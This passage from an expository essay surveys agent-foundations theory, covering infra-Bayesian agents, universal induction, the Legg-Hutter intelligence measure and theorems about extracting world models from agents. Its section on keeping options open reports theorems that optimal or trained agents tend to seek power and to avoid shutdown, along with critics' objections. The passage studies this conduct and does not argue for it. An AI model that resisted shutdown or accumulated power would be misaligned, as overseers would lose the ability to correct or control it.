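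The simplest version of the algorithm plays the same x for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It keeps a region, shaped like a stretched ball, of the combinations of x and average outcome that it treats as possible. If a new average falls outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region to include it. At the start of each block, it picks the x with the best worst case over the region, or an x for which the region contains no outcome. This version has regret of order T^(2/3). A refined version achieves √T in polynomial time, but several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

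### What the pessimism costs

The usual complaint about infra-Bayesianism is that an agent that plans for the worst will be too cautious to achieve much, and the guarantee is indeed only a minimum. If hypothesis Q is that a lever gives a reward of 1 at least 40% of the time, and it actually does so 80% of the time, an agent that averages 0.4 per step has no regret with respect to Q. The guarantee improves if the class also contains the more precise hypothesis that the lever gives the reward at least 75% of the time. The theorist therefore still has to choose a class, though its members no longer have to describe the whole world.

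As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the agent can have an ordinary prior over its hypotheses and take the worst case only within each one. Some of the most pessimistic hypotheses then do no harm. For example, the hypothesis that anything might happen gives every policy the same worst case, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The harm comes from hypotheses that make a high-reward action look dangerous.

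Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested what they describe as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. When they gave the agent a single ordinary prior, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. They then tested it on two levers whose chances of giving a reward could change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first lever and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination, and some of them pulled the first lever. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second, so the result mainly illustrates the decision rule.

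Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 units in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which holds 1 unit. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average, and taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1. The agent correctly took only the closed box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when α was below 0.55. The test involved no learning, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

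The most informative experiment involved a trap. The agent chooses between two levers, one that pays out 70% of the time and one that pays out 30% of the time, without knowing which is which. In a safe world, nothing else happens. In a risky world, pulling the better lever also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which lever is better, but has no prior over whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents below always pull the lever with the highest expected reward.

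| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. Thompson sampling barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Judging by these figures, it apparently gave up 0.4 in reward on typically 99 of 100 pulls. It learned which lever gave the higher reward but pulled the other, because the better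 lever would be trapped if the world were risky.

The mistaken Bayesian agent still gave risky worlds a 1% chance, so the experiment tests a prior with the wrong weights rather than a class that leaves out the truth. The table's figures also imply that each pull of the trapped lever had a 1% chance of catastrophe. At that rate, a Bayesian agent would avoid the better lever if it gave risky worlds more than a 4% chance. The complaint about pessimism therefore seems right here, because maximising the worst case gives the same behaviour as a moderately cautious prior and can't be adjusted when the danger is rare. Infra-Bayesianism should have a clearer advantage in worlds too complex for any available prior, but the current implementation handles only problems with few hypotheses and no changing states, and its regret still grows linearly.

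In problems with several steps, an agent's later choices can also conflict with its original plan. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $1 million if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average, but an agent that disregards the tails outcome after seeing heads will refuse to pay. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore keep an extra number with each distribution to record the value of the possibilities that observations have ruled out, so that their later choices stay consistent with their original plan.

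### Competing with rivals

The fourth response is to assume nothing about the world and prove only that the learner will do almost as well as any rival in some set. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues for this approach in prediction. It first shows that experience can't supply the missing assumption. Suppose each creature in a population computes a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18 and survives a test only if the function returns the number it was given. The tests so far have used 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all functions equally often, only 1 in 19 survivors will pass a test with a new number. One survivor, for example, computes the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19, which is correct for 4, 8 and 11 but gives 9 for 0. The survivors can do better than chance only if some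 functions were more common than others in the original population, so even evolution needs an initial bias.

Ebtekar and colleagues choose Solomonoff's bias toward short programs, but they justify it by comparing predictors. Suppose a predictor loses log₂(1/p) bits when it gave probability p to what actually happened. A mixture gives each rival q a weight of 2^(−K(q)), where K(q) is the length of q's program in bits. The mixture's probability for any sequence is then at least that weight times q's probability, so

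loss of the mixture ≤ loss of q + K(q)

This holds for every sequence, whether or not any program in the mixture describes the world correctly.

In the example of the runs of heads and tails, Laplace's rule loses about 1,900 bits over 2,047 tosses, while a predictor that gives each toss a 0.99 probability of repeating the last one loses about 97. A mixture that gives each predictor a weight of 1/2 loses at most 98 bits, even though neither predictor describes the sequence correctly, since the sequence contains no randomness.

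Ebtekar and colleagues strengthen the bound by replacing K(q) with the information that q's program contains about the data, so a rival can beat the mixture substantially only if its program already contained much of the answer. They also measure program length relative to the information the learner already has. On a computer with an internet connection, a short command can fetch the text of *Hamlet*, so a predictor that uses the text is nearly as accessible as a simple one. A predictor that contains next year's sports results is not accessible, so the learner should not be faulted for failing to match it. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but the full mixture remains uncomputable.

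The approach works for prediction because the learner can work out afterwards what every rival would have lost on the same sequence. But an agent can't tell from its history what a rival would have earned, because the rival's actions would have led to different observations. The two-button problem has only two rivals, "press A" and "press B", but no agent can guarantee to do almost as well as both. Restarts solve part of the problem, because the agent can follow each rival for some episodes and compare the results, but the number of episodes needed grows with the number of rivals.

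The agent could instead calculate what a rival's actions would have earned against the observations that actually occurred. Consider an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects earns 5 once and then 1 per round, for a total of 1,004 over 1,000 rounds. Against the opponent's recorded moves, one cooperation and 999 defections, no other sequence of actions would have earned more, so the agent has no regret by this measure. But if the agent had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the agent would have earned 3,000.

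## How does the choice of class change what is proved about agents?

Theorists must also choose a class of worlds to prove something about agents, such as how intelligent an agent is or whether it must know how its world works. Here too, a wider class usually makes a claim more general but less informative.

### A score across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* argues that a measure meant to be broad should use as large a set of environments as possible, and chooses all computable environments with a bounded total reward. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the score of a policy π is

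Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the class, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. The weights can't all be equal because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out, there are infinitely many environments. The formula favours simple ones, as AIXI's prior does.

No program can calculate this score, because none can calculate K. If a program could calculate K, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. This second program would need only a few thousand bits, so the string's complexity could not be above a million. The same argument applies to environments, since an environment can display one string forever. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes the difficulty to the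 halting problem and suggests using the speed prior instead. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also considers the original measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A practical test has to sample environments from a distribution that a computer can handle, so its results depend on that distribution.

Like AIXI, the score depends on the choice of universal machine (the reference machine). *Universal Intelligence* counts it as an advantage that this choice changes K by at most a constant. But the constant appears in an exponent, so a translator of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Even a three-bit change can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in world X and 0.1 in world Y, agent B earns the reverse, and they do equally well everywhere else. If X takes 10 bits and Y takes 13, A has the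 higher score, but B does on a machine that swaps these lengths. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested choosing the machine with the fewest states. AIXI is certain to have the highest score only if its prior uses the same machine as the measure.

*From AGI to ASI* still uses the score as an upper bound. It places human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum that ends with AIXI, though it calls this use of the score "not literal". AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the paper would compare a trained model with an AIXI that had seen the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might outperform AIXI on a narrow set of tasks. One could restrict the class to tasks that interest people, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

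Extending the class to uncomputable environments would remove the bound, because such environments have no programs and the formula could not give them weights.

### Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

A much narrower class supports a more informative theorem. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider a controlled Markov process, which is an MDP without rewards. They assume the process is finite, communicating and stationary (its transition probabilities never change), with at least two actions. The agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an extra input.

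A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if it achieves every goal up to a given depth with probability at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give goals to such an agent and watch its choices can estimate the world's transition probabilities.

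Suppose that, on a panel with three switches, flipping switch 1 when all switches are off works with probability 0.7 and otherwise does nothing. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- wait first, and then succeed at most k times in the next 100 tries of this flip
- flip switch 2 first, and then succeed more than k times in the next 100 tries

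The agent can't influence how often the flip works, so it should choose whichever outcome is more likely. The chance of at most k successes is about 0.45 at k = 69, so the agent flips switch 2, and about 0.54 at k = 70, so it waits. The observer sees the choice change at k = 70 and estimates the probability as (70 − ½)/100, or 0.695. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to make the same choices, because the worse option is more than 10% less likely to succeed than the better one. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition table.

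If p is the true probability and n is the largest goal depth the agent can handle, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each try adds two subgoals and the opening action adds one, so a goal with 100 tries has a depth of 201. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.048. For any δ below 1, the error approaches zero as the depth grows.

The proof needs a communicating world because the agent must be able to return to the same setting for every try. If the first flip blew a fuse, there would be only one try, and we could learn from this kind of goal only whether p was above or below one half. Because the world is also finite, the return is certain. In an endless row of cells where every action moves the agent right with probability 2/3 and left with probability 1/3, the agent can reach any cell from any other, but after one step to the right it has only an even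 chance of ever coming back.

The Markov property and stationarity make the tries independent, with the same probability each time. If a technician rewired the panel after 50 tries, the observer would recover only a rough average of the old and new probabilities. The second action matters because the observer has to be able to tell from the agent's first move which option it has chosen.

"General" refers to goals here, since the theorem concerns a single world. The theorem would hold even if a designer had supplied the agent's whole policy in advance, so it describes what the policy contains, not how the agent acquired it. Richens and colleagues also say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

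The result depends on the range of goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the very next state, its policy places no limits on any transition probability. For example, if every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever those effects are. Even a farsighted agent may know little about rare events. With the same depth and δ, a transition with probability 0.001 has an error bound of about 0.003, so the agent need not know that the transition is possible.

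The experiments used random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error of the estimates fell from 0.066 when the observer used goals of depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. These agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, so the experiments tested the extraction method but did not show whether agents trained in other ways contain models.

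A related theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt applies to agents that have to cope with changes in the world itself. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains that to control an outcome despite disturbances, the agent must know what causes it, what causes those causes, and so on. An agent that must succeed in more worlds therefore has to know more. Suppose a switch and a lamp always change together. An agent in that one world only needs to know that they do. If someone might unscrew the bulb or jam the switch, the agent also needs to know which one controls the other.

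### Agents that act at random or can't see

The world-model theorem assumes that the agent acts deterministically and fully observes the state, but real agents often act at random and rarely see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For randomised agents, the theorem requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options always has at least half the best chance of success, so with δ = 1/2 its choices might reveal nothing. Below that limit, the observer looks for the point where the agent's more likely choice changes. After n tries the error is at most

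√(2p(1 − p)L / n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

For the faulty switch, with 100 tries and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.074, compared with 0.048 for a deterministic agent.

The same bound holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that acts at random will eventually flip switch 1 with all the switches off, as many times as necessary, though it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Its only real decision is the opening move, and for that it has to know p.

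Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on stating goals in terms of hidden states. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that always sees the same thing can be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, because acting at random would no longer be optimal. The theorem extends to POMDPs, but only for goals that the agent may not recognise when it achieves them.

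Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. An observer can ask a deterministic agent to choose between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. If an optimal agent prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes, then p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴, so p lies between about 0.68 and 0.72. With n tries, this method's error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

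### Why optimal agents keep their options open

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about what optimal agents tend to do in finite MDPs with certain symmetries. Suppose the possibilities open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the second set into part of the first. Take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. The first action, which leaves more possibilities open, is then optimal under at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as the second. Turner and colleagues relate this to power, which they define as the best value an agent can achieve from a state, averaged across many reward functions.

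Suppose that flipping switch 3 on the three-switch panel moves the switch and then blows a fuse, which freezes the panel forever. The agent cares about its long-run average reward, so only the state where it settles matters. It can settle in any of four working states, or in any of four frozen ones, depending on how the other two switches are set when it flips switch 3. If it flips switch 3 immediately, it can reach only one of these eight states. If we shuffle eight different rewards among the states, that one gets the highest reward in 1/8 of the cases, so blowing the fuse at the first step is a mistake in the other 7/8.

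The tendency applies only to the first step. In half of the shuffles, the highest reward is in a frozen setting, so an optimal agent will keep its options open only until it reaches the right setting, and then blow the fuse on purpose.

The proof counts states, so it depends on rewards being attached to states. If rewards can depend on the whole history instead, the tendency that the theorem describes disappears. The agent has four actions at each step, even on a frozen panel where they do nothing, so the same number of histories follows each first action. Every reward rule that favours blowing the fuse therefore has a counterpart that favours waiting.

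Critics have questioned both the shuffling and the assumption of optimality. Giving every shuffle equal weight resembles the uniform averaging in the no-free-lunch theorems, but over reward functions instead of worlds. Designers choose rewards for a purpose, though, and could choose one for which blowing the fuse is best. Training also doesn't generally produce an optimal policy. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that such theorems don't establish that AI systems are likely to seek power, and Turner himself has cautioned against applying results about optimal policies to trained ones.

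Later work addresses some of these objections. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with the weaker condition that changing the agent's target can redirect its behaviour towards many different outcomes. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent had received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This set of goals is more realistic, but the result still depends on how likely each goal in it is. The original theorem seems convincing as an account of why keeping options open is useful for many goals, but much weaker as a prediction about a particular agent.

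### Does success require the structure of an agent?

The agent structure problem is whether a policy that succeeds across many worlds must contain a model of the world, a way to plan with it, and some representation of what it values. In a loose formal version, the policy and environment exchange actions and observations as usual, but the policy is a machine with its own memory, just as the environment has a state.

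We run every policy in every world of the class for t steps, and keep the policies that perform within δ of the ideal and whose programs have at most n bits. The hoped-for theorem is that every remaining policy scores at least 1 − ε on a scale of agent structure from 0 to 1, where ε depends on t, δ and n. Ideally, ε would approach zero as t grows and δ shrinks. This is not yet a precise conjecture, because it doesn't define the scale.

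The length limit is there to exclude lookup tables, which can copy any behaviour without planning. If each observation is one bit, a table covering 30 steps needs about two billion rows, while a program that computes the same actions may be short. But if the limit is too low, no policy in the set will perform well.

The candidate classes range from Markov processes and differential equations to all computable environments, and even every mathematically possible rule. Their state spaces may be finite or infinite, and their rules may be deterministic or random. The class has to include varied environments, because in mazes without loops an agent can succeed by following the wall, without a model or a plan.

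A very large class doesn't guarantee a positive answer either. If we measure performance across the computable environments by the Legg-Hutter score, Leike's result implies that, for some reference machines, a policy that does nothing comes close to the highest score and so would pass the test. If we instead require success in every world up to some complexity, Legg's lower bound suggests that the policy must be about that complex, which conflicts with the limit on length.

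In a small finite world, by contrast, a lookup table can be short enough to pass. For the ordinary panel of three switches, a table with one action for each combination of setting and goal has 64 entries. With 30 switches, the table would have about 10¹⁸ entries, but the rule "flip the first switch that differs from the goal" takes a few lines and involves no search. A class that requires planning therefore needs worlds without such shortcuts. It must also exclude worlds so irregular that every good policy is too long to pass.

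Even then, the parts of an agent might not be separate. A program could repeatedly simulate a possible world, adjust its plan slightly to suit that world, and then erase the simulation. After enough repetitions, it could reach the same plan as an agent with an explicit model, without ever storing one. This would probably take more computation, so a theorem might have to limit the program's running time as well as its length.

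The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes are only about the world model. Even a lookup table that does no planning could satisfy their assumptions, and an observer could extract a model from it.

Researchers have also calculated how much information an optimal policy for a single reward function provides about its world. Suppose all transition tables with S states and A actions are equally likely, and the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. Relabelling the actions in any state gives an equally likely world, so each action is equally likely to be the best one there. Learning the optimal policy therefore provides S · log₂ A bits of information about the world, or 16 bits for 8 states and 4 actions. But if every world in the class has the same optimal policy, as with panels whose goal is always "all on", the policy provides no information about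 which of them the agent is in.
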